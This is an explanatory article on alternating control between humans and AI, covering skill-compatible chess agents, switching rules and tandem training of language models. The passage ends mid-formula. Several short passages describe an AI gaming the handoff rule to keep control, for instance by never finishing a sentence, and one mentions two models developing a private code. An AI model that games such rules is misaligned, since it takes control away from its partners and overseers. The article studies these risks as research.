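# Alternating Control Between a Human and an AI on One Shared Task

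## What changes when a human and an AI take turns

In alternating control, a human and an AI system act on the same task at different moments, and each leaves the other the resulting situation. Suppose a club player and a chess engine share the white pieces and may not communicate. A coin toss before each of White's moves decides which of them plays it. The engine is far stronger than any human player, but it can still lose the game for the pair by playing a brilliant sacrifice that works only if White's next move is exact. Half the time, the human will have to make that move without knowing what the sacrifice was for.

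In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built almost exactly this game and named it Stochastic Tag Team. The important difference is that no person played, because the weaker seat went to Maia, a program that imitates human players of a chosen rating. The researchers started from a common complaint about training with an engine. A player copies the recommended move, the opponent replies, and the player has an excellent position but no idea how to continue.

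Chess is a convenient example because everyone agrees on what counts as a good result and a strong engine can score any position. The same problem can arise when a car returns control to its driver halfway through a manoeuvre, or when a coding agent leaves a programmer a half-finished change. "Weaker" means weaker at the task, and the weaker partner isn't always the human. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation to coding agents and treats the human as the reliable but expensive controller and the AI as the cheap but more error-prone one.

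### Taking turns, blending and advising

Under blended control, the human's input and the AI's input go into one action at the same moment. A lane-keeping system does this when it adds torque to the steering wheel while the driver is also turning it. A common recipe is a weighted sum:

u = α · u_AI + (1 − α) · u_human

Here u is the command that reaches the machine, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the AI's share of it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), a robotics paper, treats switching as the special case in which α is always either 0 or 1.

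That is fine as algebra, but it hides what is hard about taking turns. The weight α describes whose command counts right now. It contains nothing about the situation the person inherits when α drops back to zero, and in the shared chess game that is most of the problem. (Nor would α = 0.5 mean anything in chess, where there is no average of a knight move and a bishop move. Blending needs continuous quantities like force or speed, so it mostly happens on steering wheels and robot arms.)

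In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished "sharing" control, when a human and a computer work on a task at the same time, from "trading" control, when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022) that one driver can do both, sharing control of the steering with a wheel that nudges and trading control of the speed with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. They also complain that even specialists now say "shared control" for nearly any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and a person matters. The terms "blended" for shared control and "alternating" for traded control are harder to confuse. Shared autonomy, the robotics field in which a person and a machine jointly control one device, covers both.

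When an engine only recommends a move, the human still decides and acts. For that reason, de Winter and colleagues do not count warnings and decision aids as shared control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which calls out "climb, climb, climb" when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the call if they are sure it is wrong, and the system cannot move the controls itself. A pilot or player can do something else if the advice is bad or too clever to follow, whereas under alternating control the engine has already made its move.

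### Who acts next

The simplest rule for switching control is a fixed order. In pair Go, for example, two partners take turns placing stones for their side, regardless of the position on the board. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) test pairs of language models the same way, with a strong model and a weak one writing alternate steps of a mathematical solution.

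In the tag-team chess game, chance decides who moves next. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) also uses chance. Two models write one answer together, and a coin toss at each boundary between units of text, such as words, picks the next writer. The randomness forces the strong model to be ready for a handoff anywhere, and West, Anderson and colleagues also want it to keep that model from learning tricks. An AI may still be able to exploit the coin toss if it can influence when the toss happens. When Jiao and colleagues trained their own strong model, they chose word boundaries over sentence boundaries, reasoning that a model could otherwise keep control by never finishing a sentence.

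Often the human decides when to switch control. For example, someone supervising a coding agent can let it run and take over when it looks for a file in the wrong place. In Yan and colleagues' model, the human chooses how readily to take control or give it back, and how much effort to spend checking the AI's work while in charge. Every switch carries a penalty, which discourages the human from taking over at each small error.

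In other systems, the AI decides when control changes hands. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, uses the term "agent delegation" for an AI that passes a task to a person when it cannot do the task or lacks confidence. In one of these experiments, by Hemmer and colleagues, delegation improved both performance and people's satisfaction, whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating. An AI can also take control from a person, as automatic emergency braking does without the driver's permission.

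A third party can also decide who has control. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, train a separate program to choose who acts now, based on the current situation and who acted last. They train it to minimize the sum of three penalties: one for what goes wrong in the task, one for giving control to that particular agent, and one for switching. They include the switching penalty because each switch adds to the human's mental load. They tested the method only in a driving simulation, and for simplicity they assume that switching doesn't change how either partner behaves, which seems doubtful for people.

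*Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) mixes these rules, giving both partners a say in who has control, though not an equal one. While the human has control, the AI gets it only if the human offers and the AI accepts. While the AI has control, the human can demand it back. The demand always succeeds if the AI is asking for relief at the same moment, and otherwise succeeds with some probability. Banik and Hovakimyan prove that, if both partners want the same thing, a human in control should hand over only when the expected cost from then on is lower with the AI in control by at least the partners' combined switching costs.

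### What an action is worth when someone else may continue

A state is the current situation, which in chess is the position on the board. An action is anything a player can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a club player's policy in a tricky position might give the right move a 30% probability and spread the remaining 70% over plausible mistakes.

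Outside games, the state a partner considers when deciding whether to take over has to include recent errors as well as the visible work. Yan and colleagues compare two coding projects of equal quality, one with a clean recent history and one in which the agent has just made an invalid tool call or a false claim about its surroundings. The two probably deserve different treatment. In logs of real coding agents, a statistical model that tracked earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a matched model that did not. The test set held only 52 incidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

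The last term is the action value, written Q, which is the expected final result of taking an action now, given who acts afterwards and how they act. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, an action value of 0.90 means that the side taking the action would score, on average, nine points in ten games continued after it.

An ordinary chess engine handles "who acts afterwards and how" in one particular way, which is that the engine itself makes every later move for its side. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues note that researchers have built most reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) on the same assumption, that "they will take all actions". In symbols:

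Q_solo(s, a) = E[ max_b Q_solo(s′, b) ]

Here s is the current state and a is the action. After the opponent replies, the side faces a new state s′, where it can choose among actions b. E is an average over whatever is uncertain, such as the opponent's reply. The formula uses the maximum because the engine will pick the best follow-up.

Now let a partner move next with probability q, following a policy π. The team value of the same action is

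Q_team(s, a) = E[ (1 − q) · max_b Q_team(s′, b) + q · Σ_b π(b | s′) · Q_team(s′, b) ]

The AI gets the turn with probability 1 − q and picks the best follow-up, as before. The partner gets it with probability q, in which case an average over the partner's likely actions replaces the maximum.

An average is never higher than the maximum, so the solo value is too high whenever the partner might act and might err. The size of this error varies between actions, so it can change which action ranks highest. The error is small in positions where most follow-ups are fine and large in positions where only one works, and the solo formula gives an engine no reason to avoid the second kind. The error also builds up because the partner may get more than one later turn, which is why Q_team appears on both sides of the equation.

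The switching rule determines q, the probability that the partner acts next. If a fair coin decides who acts, q is always 0.5. Under strict rotation, q is 1 after the AI acts and 0 after the partner acts. When the AI, its partner or a manager decides, q depends on the state, so the AI's own actions can change it.

### Two moves compared

Suppose the engine has two candidate moves. Move A is sharp and worth 0.90 if the AI continues. A weak partner finds the right follow-up only 30% of the time, and otherwise the value drops to 0.20. Move B is quieter and worth 0.75 if the AI continues. The partner finds a good follow-up 90% of the time, and a miss costs little, since the value then drops only to 0.60. If the partner moves next, the two are worth:

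A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41

B: 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.735

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| AI certain to move next (q = 0) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Fair coin (q = 0.5) | 0.655 | 0.7425 |
| Partner certain to move next (q = 1) | 0.41 | 0.735 |

An ordinary engine uses only the top row and plays A. If a fair coin decides who moves, B is better by almost nine points in a hundred games. If the partner gets the turn with probability q, A is worth 0.90 − 0.49q and B is worth 0.75 − 0.015q. These are equal at q = 0.15 / 0.475, or about 0.32, so A is the better move only if the partner gets fewer than roughly one turn in three.

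(The example looks just one turn ahead and takes the later values as given, where the full formula would carry on to the end of the game. The shortcut isn't silly. One of the agents that Hamade and colleagues built does something close to it, averaging over who might make the next two moves and leaving the rest to an ordinary engine's evaluation.)

When the coin comes up for the AI, B gives the pair 0.75 instead of the 0.90 it would have with A. Choosing B therefore loses 0.15 in half of all cases and gains 0.325 in the other half. If B's figures stay the same, A overtakes B under a fair coin once the partner's chance of finding A's follow-up rises above 55%.

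The same figures show why it matters who controls q. An AI that adjusts to its partner and plays B gets 0.7425, while one that plays A and finds a way to keep the next turn for itself gets 0.90. So where an AI can keep the next turn, training that rewards only the pair's result rewards doing so more than being easy to follow. The unfinished sentence that worried Jiao and colleagues is an example of an AI keeping the turn.

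### Adapting, repairing and overriding

Adapting means choosing actions based on what the partner will probably do next, as the AI does when it plays B under a fair coin. This requires a partner model, a prediction of what this partner does in a given situation. The 30% and 90% in the example come from such a model. Overestimating and underestimating the partner can both lose points. If the AI believes the partner will follow up A 60% of the time when the true rate is 30%, it values A at 0.76 and plays it, but the pair gets only 0.655. If the true rate is 80% and the AI still believes 30%, it plays B and misses a move worth 0.83. The loss happens to be 0.0875 in both cases.

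To repair is to reduce the harm of a partner's poor action without changing the partner's aim or taking away their turn. Suppose the engine has played A, the coin has come up for the human, and the human has seen the attack but started it with the wrong move, leaving the position worth 0.20. On its next turn, the engine can look for a move that limits the damage and keeps the attack going. Because 0.20 already assumes the best possible play from there, a repair made after the mistake can only stop the position from getting worse.

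Repair helps more when the AI can correct its partner's action before it takes effect, which is possible with a robot arm but not under the rules of chess. Suppose the AI catches half of its partner's misses in time and turns them into the right follow-up. Under a fair coin, A is then worth 0.7775 and B about 0.746, so A is the better move again. How cautious the AI should be with its own moves therefore depends on how well it can repair its partner's mistakes.

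Repairing a partner's move requires knowing the partner's goal. A move that looks like a botched attack may be the sound beginning of a different plan, and "fixing" it would wreck that plan. Sometimes the goal is obvious. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, got a ground-proximity warning and immediately tried to climb, but they failed to retract the speed brake they had extended to descend. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash, and that it's hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and the speed brake at the same time. The mechanism would have helped the pilots climb, as they were already trying to do, while leaving them in control.

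Overriding means replacing the partner's action or taking the partner's turn. In the example, the coin gives the human the turn after move A, but the engine moves anyway, so the pair gets 0.90 instead of 0.41. Overriding scores highest on these figures, but they are the engine's own. An override is right only if the AI's judgement is better than the partner's in that particular state, and the AI cannot establish this from its own evaluation, because anything the evaluation misses is missing from both figures. This is a small worry in chess, where engines judge nearly every position better than people do. The main drawback of overriding there is that the human is no longer playing.

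In most other work this problem is larger. Inagaki describes a ground-collision system for combat aircraft that deals with it by giving the pilot a chance to act first. The computer gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. A pilot who keeps heading for the ground after that warning is very unlikely to be acting on better information than the computer.

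## Choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow

An AI that adapts to a weaker partner changes only its own moves, so any gain has to come from the positions it leaves for that partner. Hamade and colleagues measured this gain in chess. They built three agents meant to play well with a weak partner, paired each with one, and had each pair play a team led by an ordinary superhuman engine. All three pairs beat the engine's team, even though the agents lose badly to the same engine when they play it alone.

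The researchers wanted the strong agent to have skill-compatibility, the ability to perform well together with a much weaker agent. They tested for it by interrupting the strong agent at any point, putting the weak one in its place, and seeing whether the weak one could still play well from there.

### The engines and the two games

The ordinary engine was Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position and produces an estimate of the chance of winning and a list of promising moves, and a tree search uses both to explore what might follow. Leela learned by self-play, from games against copies of itself. Hamade and colleagues used a small network and let it examine 1,500 positions per move, which they estimate gives a rating of about 3050. That is superhuman, though far from the best Leela can do. (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026),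 in *Chessformer*, report that a new network design has since added more than 100 rating points to Leela.)

Maia, the weak partner, was trained on tens of millions of human games at one rating, solely to predict the move the person played. It doesn't search ahead. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, found that the natural ways of weakening an ordinary engine do not make it match people at any particular level. Most of the experiments use Maia 1100, which learned from players at roughly the 20th percentile of the chess site Lichess.

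In the tag-team game, the new agent and a Maia play against Leela and an identical Maia. The coin decides which partner moves on each side. Some sequences of tosses favour White or Black, so the researchers played each sequence twice, with the teams swapping colours.

The other game is hand and brain, a chess variant popular with amateurs and grandmasters. The strong partner is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The weak partner is the "hand" and decides which knight to move and where. Control passes from the strong partner to the weak one within every move. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks moves he knows are not the best because they suit his partner. In the experiments, Maia drew its move at random from its own predicted probabilities, so that no brain could know exactly what its hand would do.

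### Three designs

Tree is the simplest of the three agents. It runs the same kind of tree search as Leela, but Maia's network supplies both the candidate moves and the evaluations. The search therefore explores what an 1100-rated player might do next, rather than a very strong one, and gives little attention to brilliant continuations that the weaker player would hardly consider. Tree needs no strong engine, and it works the same way in both games, except that as a brain it announces only the type of piece.

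Expector calculates the effect of the coin directly. In the tag-team game it takes five leading candidate moves and looks at the next two moves after each, the opponents' reply and its own team's next turn. Either team's move could fall to its strong or its weak member, which makes four equally likely cases. Expector plays out each case with a model of whoever would be moving, asks a quick version of Leela for the resulting win probability, and picks the move with the best average:

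V(m) = ¼ · [ w(m, SS) + w(m, SW) + w(m, WS) + w(m, WW) ]

The first letter stands for the opponents' player who replies, strong (S) or weak (W), and the second stands for the player who then moves for Expector's team. As the brain, Expector takes Maia's three most likely moves with each type of piece, averages their win probabilities weighted by how likely Maia is to play each move, and names the type with the highest average.

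This is the team value from the previous section, cut off after two moves. It also depends on information that no real partner provides, because Expector simulates its partner with the same Maia program that the partner runs. Hamade and colleagues therefore call it a gold standard.

Attuned instead learns from experience. The researchers generated 10,000 games between two Leela–Maia teams and continued Leela's training on them. Its evaluations therefore reflect how positions turn out when Maia makes about half the moves, and it needs no separate model of its partner during play. Eight repetitions of the training gave scores between 53.5% and 56.0%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

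Attuned's network learns to suggest Maia's moves as well as Leela's. The researchers expected this to do harm, but a version they trained only on Leela's moves, using more games, was a worse teammate. It scored 52% in the tag-team game, compared with 55% for the original, even though it was much stronger at ordinary chess, where it scored 36.5% against Leela. The researchers suspect that a network that has learned Maia's habits can anticipate them when it searches.

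### Results against Leela's team

The measure is win-share, which counts a draw as half a win, so 50% means the teams are equal. Each figure comes from 1,000 to 10,000 games and has a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points, usually about half a point.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
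| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(Elsewhere in the paper the hand-and-brain scores of Expector and Attuned appear as 55.0% and 56.0%, which makes no difference to the argument. Expector has no ordinary-chess score as a brain because that version names pieces and doesn't choose moves.)

The last column shows that the new agents are weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, so playing strength does not explain their results. By the usual rating formula, a score of 14% corresponds to a player about 300 points weaker than Leela, and 0.5% to one about 900 points weaker. Tree has almost no chance against Leela when both play alone, but it beats Leela when each has a Maia as its partner.

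A weaker engine's advantage as a partner does not come just from playing more like Maia. A second Maia is the engine most like Maia, yet as the strong partner it loses heavily in both games (bottom row). In hand and brain, Maia scored 27.5% against Leela's team with a second Maia as its brain, compared with 40% with no brain at all.

### Where the points come from

Hamade and colleagues then went through the tag-team games move by move. They define a move's loss as the number of percentage points by which it lowers the team's win probability, as estimated by Leela, so a perfect move has a loss of zero.

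| Average loss per move, in points | Tree's games | Expector's games | Attuned's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| The new agent | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Maia on Leela's team | 4.46 | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| Maia on the new agent's team | 3.57 | 3.37 | 3.77 |

The two Maias are the same program, yet the one on Leela's team always plays worse. Expector's own moves lose 0.21 points more than Leela's, but its Maia loses 0.84 points less than Leela's Maia. Expector's team therefore comes out 0.63 points ahead for each pair of moves, one by each partner. Tree creates a slightly larger gap between the Maias (0.89 points), but its own weaker moves offset nearly all of it, leaving its team 0.13 points ahead per pair. Attuned's team comes out 0.16 points ahead.

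The new agents may give up less than they appear to. Leela's evaluation of each move assumes that a player like Leela will continue the game, so it is the solo value again. When Expector avoids a sharp move that its partner would misplay, this evaluation counts the decision as a loss even though it was right for the team.

The gap between the two Maias was widest in nearly won positions. This makes sense, since a weak player has a lot to lose in a winning position but can't do much harm or good in a lost one.

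### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

The gap between the Maias combines two possible effects. The new agent may be helping its own partner by leaving it easier positions, or tricking the opposing Maia by leaving it harder ones. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who cares about human partners.

The coin tosses make it possible to separate them, because the opposing Maia sometimes replies to a move by Expector and sometimes to a move by Expector's partner. It lost 1.38 points more when replying to Expector, and that difference is Expector's tricking effect. The effect was 0.54 for Tree and 0.25 for Attuned. For Leela it was zero or slightly negative, so Leela's moves were no harder for a weak opponent to answer than Maia's were.

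Helping takes longer to show up because an opponent moves in between. When the opposing Leela made that move, Expector's partner lost 1.88 points less following up a move by Expector than following up one of its own. When the opposing Maia made it, the benefit fell to 0.61 points, probably because Expector had been setting a trap for Maia. Leela's own helping effect in the two cases was 0.12 and 0.30 points, respectively. Tree helped slightly more than Leela, and Attuned showed no clear helping effect.

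Attuned seems to work more slowly, by influencing which positions the game reaches. When the researchers gave Leela and Attuned the same positions, Maia's next move was only about 0.1 points worse after Attuned's choice than after Leela's. But Maia lost about half a point more in the positions that Attuned's team reached than in those that Leela's team reached, whichever of the two engines had just moved. Expector has a large immediate effect but no benefit beyond the two moves it calculates.

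Hamade and colleagues also built two cut-down versions of Expector. One looks only at the opponents' next move, so it can only trick them. The other assumes, wrongly, that Leela will always reply for the opponents, so it gains nothing from setting traps and can only help its partner. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full agent.

Tricking only works against an opponent who can be tricked. Two language models writing one mathematical solution don't have an opponent, and neither does a person sharing a robot arm with a controller. A car shares the road with people who make mistakes, but it should not exploit them. The 57.0% is therefore a better guide than the headline 66.5% to how much adapting might help in other tasks. Helping alone is still useful, accounting for about seven of the 16.5 points by which Expector beats an even score.

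The difference between winning and helping is starker in hand and brain. The researchers compared each move Maia made as a hand with the move it would have made without being told which piece to use. Expector's instructions improved Maia's moves by 0.30 points on average. Tree's made them 0.22 points worse, yet anyone choosing an assistant by team score alone would pick Tree, the best brain of the three. Part of the explanation is that Tree was good at tricking opponents. When it got Maia to switch to the move it wanted, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same with its Maia. Tree's partner also faced easier positions. It would have lost 3.29 points per move without instructions, against 3.75 for Leela's partner, so it still came out ahead of Leela's partner after Tree's unhelpful instructions.

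Tricking does work on people. In odds chess, the stronger side starts without a piece, and an engine that has given up its queen can win only if the human makes mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that the versions of Leela built for this game improved with deeper search only up to a point, about 800 positions per move when giving queen odds. Beyond that, they began to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. A modified search that avoids this problem gained them 150 rating points against humans online. An ordinary search assumes good replies from the opponent and good follow-ups from its own side, and both assumptions hurt its results when a person makes those moves.

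### Partners the agents were not built for

In the main experiments, each agent was paired with exactly the partner its designers had prepared it for. Hamade and colleagues relaxed this condition in three ways, and the results got worse as the partner became less familiar.

They first varied the partner's rating. They built a second set of agents for Maia 1900, the strongest Maia then available, and swapped partners between the two sets. They also changed the opposing team's Maia.

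| Win-share against Leela's team | Built for Maia 1100, playing with Maia 1900 | Built for Maia 1900, playing with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag team, Tree | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Tag team, Expector | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Tag team, Attuned | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Hand and brain, Tree | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Hand and brain, Expector | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Hand and brain, Attuned | 37.5% | 54.0% |

Every agent built for the better player still beat Leela's team when it got the weaker one, but three of the six agents built for the weaker player lost when they got the better one. According to the researchers, an agent expecting an 1100-rated player takes more risks to exploit that player's mistakes, and the risks backfire when a 1900-rated player doesn't make those mistakes. An agent that expects too strong a player only misses some chances to set traps. If that is right, the difference comes largely from tricking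 opponents, and it would be rash to conclude that an AI should generally overestimate its partner. In the two-move example of the previous section, where no opponent could be tricked, overestimating and underestimating the partner did equal harm.

The researchers next took 23 versions of Maia, each trained further to imitate one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900, and paired each with an Expector whose only model of its partner was the generic Maia nearest in rating. The median score was 53.3%. Expector's team was significantly ahead of Leela's in 18 of the 23 cases, and the other five showed no significant difference after 3,000 games. A generic model of a player of about the same strength is therefore enough to get some benefit, but most of the advantage is lost. In a direct comparison for one player rated 1650, an Expector with a generic model scored 57% and one with a model of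 that player scored 68%, each give or take two points.

The last test changed the partner's style. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it played at the level of Maia 1100. Its mistakes were different, though. Expector and Attuned, both built for Maia, scored 44% with it, worse than plain Leela, which makes no allowance for its partner. An Expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it and 43.5% with Maia. A rating alone is therefore a poor partner model. An agent needs to adapt to the particular mistakes its partner makes, and adapting to the wrong ones can do more harm than not adapting.

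### Tests with people

Every partner so far has been a program. Hamade and colleagues call experiments with human players the natural next step, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment with their agents.

The closest experiment is in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026). They trained a network on 256 million positions from human games to predict what a player of a given rating will do and how the game will probably end. Their method, Valuemax, picks the move with the best expected result if the human makes all the later moves. In the team-value formula, this amounts to setting q, the chance that the partner acts next, to 1 for the rest of the game.

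Twenty players from local chess clubs played a total of 600 games. Each game began from a prepared position in which one move had just been made for the player. The move came from Stockfish, Valuemax or a human, and the player then finished the game at a fast time limit against a human-like program of similar strength. Control changed hands only once per game instead of alternating, but the experiment does test whether a real person can play on from the position an engine leaves.

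For players rated below 2000, Valuemax's moves led to significantly better results than Stockfish's, and among the weakest players the difference was more than 35 percentage points. For players rated between 2000 and 2400, there was no difference.

Those effects are very large for one move, largely because of how the positions were chosen. Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for Valuemax, because ordinary positions would have required tens of thousands of games. In simulations from random positions, a single Valuemax move beat Stockfish's by a little over two points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400.

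The model had predicted a gap of 20 points or more at every level, so it was wrong about both the strongest and the weakest players. Strong players apparently follow up Stockfish's moves better than the model predicts, and weak players may follow them up even worse than it predicts. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted gaps also tends to select those where the model's predictions are most wrong, which could account for some of the missing effect among strong players. The experiment also can't separate helping the partner from tricking the opponent. The opponent was a fallible, human-like program, and Valuemax's predictions assume such an opponent, so some of its best moves may have been traps.

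In their simulations where the AI could step in many times during a game, Valuemax beat Stockfish only while the AI's share of the moves stayed below a limit. The limit was around half of all moves for players rated 800 and around 5% for players rated 2400. Valuemax assumes that the human will make every later move, which becomes less true the more often the AI steps in. Beyond the limit, it is better for the AI to play the strongest move and rely on being able to step in again.

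People have also played hand and brain with an AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 club players with a Maia rated 1500 and let the players choose on every turn whether to be the hand or the brain. The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four against programs matched to each player's rating. The study compared no other AI partners, and this Maia did not adjust its play to suit its teammate, so the results provide little evidence about skill-compatibility.

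The interviews are more useful because they show that some players in the hand role tried to interpret the brain's choice of piece, which Maia never does. One player, told to move a certain piece, wondered whether there was "some deeper reasoning" behind the choice. Another came to believe that the AI was playing badly on purpose. A skill-compatible brain will sometimes name a slightly inferior piece because it is easier to handle, and a person who looks for a hidden reason for that choice could do worse than Maia, which just picks a likely move.

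### Better models of human players

Expector scored best when it had an exact model of its partner, so its value to a person depends on how well a program can predict people. On a test set of about 884,000 positions, Monroe and colleagues found that the original Maia predicts 51.6% of human moves, its successor Maia-2 52.0%, and their own Maia-3 57.1%. No model will get close to 100%, because the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points this out and studies how to model an individual from a few games. Such models could help Expector, since using the 1650-rated player's own model added about 11 points to its score.

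Part of the improvement comes from using the time and the preceding moves as well as the position. *Otter* (2026) uses all three and predicts 55.2% of moves on its own test set, compared with 47.6% for a version given only the position. The usefulness of earlier moves suggests a difficulty for alternating control, because these models learn from games in which one person made all the moves for a side and could follow a plan. A person who takes over from an engine inherits a position that came partly from a different plan, and may well play it differently from someone who had made all the earlier moves.

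An adaptive agent also needs to predict more than its partner's most likely move. To choose between a sharp move and a quiet one, it must estimate how often the partner will go wrong after each, which depends heavily on the time left on the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models on Lichess games, only one of which received the clock time as input. Human players lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had plenty of time and 1.36 pawns when less than 5% of their starting time remained. The model with clock input matched this decline closely, while the other played worse than humans when time was ample and better than them when it was short.

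In positions where people were in severe time trouble, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model given the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first model the same positions with a comfortable amount of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0%, so the difference came from the time, not the positions. The Maia models are not trained on this part of the game, because their developers discard every position after a player first drops below 30 seconds. An agent that relied on one of them would overestimate its partner in severe time trouble and keep choosing sharp moves that the partner had only a few seconds to follow up.

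## Training language models to survive random handoffs

The chess engine Attuned learned to suit a weak partner by training on games played by mixed teams. West and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that write an answer together, and called the method tandem training.

### Why a correct answer can be hard to continue

Language models now acquire much of their mathematical skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Because only the answer is rewarded, training does not remove invented abbreviations or skipped steps that don't harm the answer.

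In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift as the statistical distance between human text and the model's text, and prove that rewarding only final answers puts no upper limit on it. They also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a strong model must be hard to follow, because their measure covers final answers as well as reasoning. Since human text contains wrong answers, a model that wrote textbook English and never made a mistake would have unlimited drift. Sullivan and Koller argue that a model solving problems people get wrong must at least reason differently from people. That seems right, but new reasoning can still be written in plain words, so the theorem leaves open how much reward a model would have to give up to write clearly.

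Measurements suggest that reasoning from stronger models tends to be less useful to weaker ones, though the relationship is loose. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of correct reasoning from 12 models and recorded how often they reached the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning was −0.39. The most accurate model ranked second to last in usefulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a strong model's reasoning doesn't have to be hard to continue.

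### One answer, two writers

In tandem training, both models read the question and everything either has written so far. Each proposes the next token, which is a word or part of one. At the start of each word, a fair coin flip determines which model's proposal is used, and that model continues until the next word begins. The models can communicate only through the text. At the end, a program checks the final number, and training updates only the strong model. Keeping the weak model frozen also prevents the two from developing a private code together.

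Each word the strong model chooses therefore gets credit or blame for what happened afterwards, including what the weak model did with it. Training estimates the team value from the first section by trying many joint answers, instead of calculating it from a partner model. Nobody has to define clear writing in advance, which West and colleagues consider a major advantage because clarity depends on the reader and is hard to specify in a prompt or a scoring rule.

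They tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of 8,792 grade-school word problems that typically take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The strong model, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on these problems, solved 39% of the test set. The weak model, the general chat version of Llama 2, solved 24%. The strong model had also learned from its training data to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets, as in "14 / 2 = «14/2=7» 7". The weak model never did this, so the brackets served as a measurable form of jargon.

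Twenty updates of tandem training cut the share of the strong model's answers containing the brackets from 99% to zero. Its accuracy was 33% at that point and later settled at around 30%, still above the weak model's 24%. The strong model therefore changed its style and kept most of its skill, but these figures come from it answering alone and don't measure how well the pair worked together.

To check that the partner caused the change, West and colleagues trained the same strong model by the same method without a partner. The brackets stayed in 99% of its answers throughout. Accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, so the learning method, not the partner, probably caused that drop. The method trained the model only on correct answers. Easy problems produce more of these, and the researchers suspect that the model gradually adapted to easy problems.

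The control does not show why the partner made a difference. In the main experiments, the strong model learned from every word of a correct joint answer, including the half or so that the weak model had written, so it was partly imitating its partner. Imitation could have removed the brackets even if they had never confused the weak model.

A follow-up experiment helps with both problems. The researchers used wrong answers as negative examples and cut the weight of the weak model's words to a fifth. Accuracy stayed at around 40%, and the brackets still disappeared. They had chosen these settings based on the pair's accuracy on held-out problems, without looking at the brackets. Imitation is a less likely explanation here, but it remains possible because the weak model's words still had some weight.

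The researchers also had the weak model work in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian while the strong model still received its questions in English. The strong model switched from English to its partner's language within 50 updates, or 80 for Bulgarian. This adaptation has a drawback, since someone who asked the Bulgarian-trained model a question in English would get an answer in Bulgarian. Tandem training makes the strong model's writing suit the partner it trained with, so other readers benefit only if they resemble that partner.

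### Competition mathematics

GSM8K is easy by current standards, and Llama 2 is an old model. Jiao and colleagues applied tandem training to modern RLVR, with long reasoning and competition problems, and called the method Tandem RLVR. They started with two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained one on about 40,000 problems while the other stayed frozen. The weak partner is therefore the strong model as it was before this training, and a gap in ability develops only as training proceeds.

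The pair writes eight answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the training compares it with the other seven:

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

A is called the advantage. If two of the eight answers are correct, those two have a positive advantage and the other six a negative one. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training then changes the strong model so as to lower

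L = −E[ Σ A · log π(y_t | x, y_<t) ], summed only over tokens the strong model wrote

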